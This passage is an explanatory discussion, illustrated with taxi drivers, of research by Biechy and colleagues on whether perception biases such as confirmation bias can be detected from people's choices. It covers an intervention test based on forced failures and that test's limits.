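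Suppose a driver often waits at a taxi stand where 60 percent of waits succeed. The driver notices 90 percent of the successful waits and remembers 30 percent of the failed ones as successes, so the stand seems to succeed 0.9 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 66 percent of the time. If the errors at other stands follow the same pattern, this driver will behave exactly like an unbiased driver in a city where the stands really have the rates that the biased driver perceives. An observer therefore cannot distinguish the two drivers by their choices, however many are recorded.

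Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. The more confident the driver is that a stand is good, the less likely they are to register a bad wait there. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person has a nonzero probability of getting stuck with an inferior option forever. Whether passive observation could detect this bias is still an open question.

They show that an intervention can detect the bias. The observer makes the favored option fail many times in a row and then watches the next choice. An unbiased person will have lost faith in the option and will probably switch, while a biased person will have explained the failures away and will probably stay. If the person starts out confident enough, the observer can calculate in advance how many failures are needed to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below a chosen level, such as 5 percent.

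The test doesn't work for every bias. If someone misses some successes but always recognizes a failure, forced failures look the same to them as to an unbiased person, so their responses don't reveal the bias. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows how both kinds of people learn and how confident they are at the start.

A dispatcher could use this method to test whether a driver overrates the airport, by sending the driver there for a series of fruitless waits. That would cost the driver money, and the result could be wrong. The model assumes that success rates never change, but a sensible driver might blame a fruitless wait on a canceled flight and expect the next day to be normal. The dispatcher would then mistake good judgment for confirmation bias.

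It would not help with the $150 target. If the dispatcher withheld $30 of fares on Tuesday, the loss-averse driver and the rule-follower would both notice the shortfall and work 1.5 hours longer to reach $150. Neither driver has misperceived anything. A large enough raise could make them behave differently, as the $40 day did in the first example, but the observer would still have to decide whether the loss-averse driver's feelings should count.

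Biechy and colleagues avoid that decision by defining an unbiased person as one who perceives the objective reward. This definition is reasonable when the question is whether a passenger turned up. If an observer applied it to earnings and treated the day's takings as the objective reward, a driver who saw $140 as a failure would be biased by definition. An observer who treated the driver's satisfaction as the reward would conclude from the same responses that the driver was unbiased.
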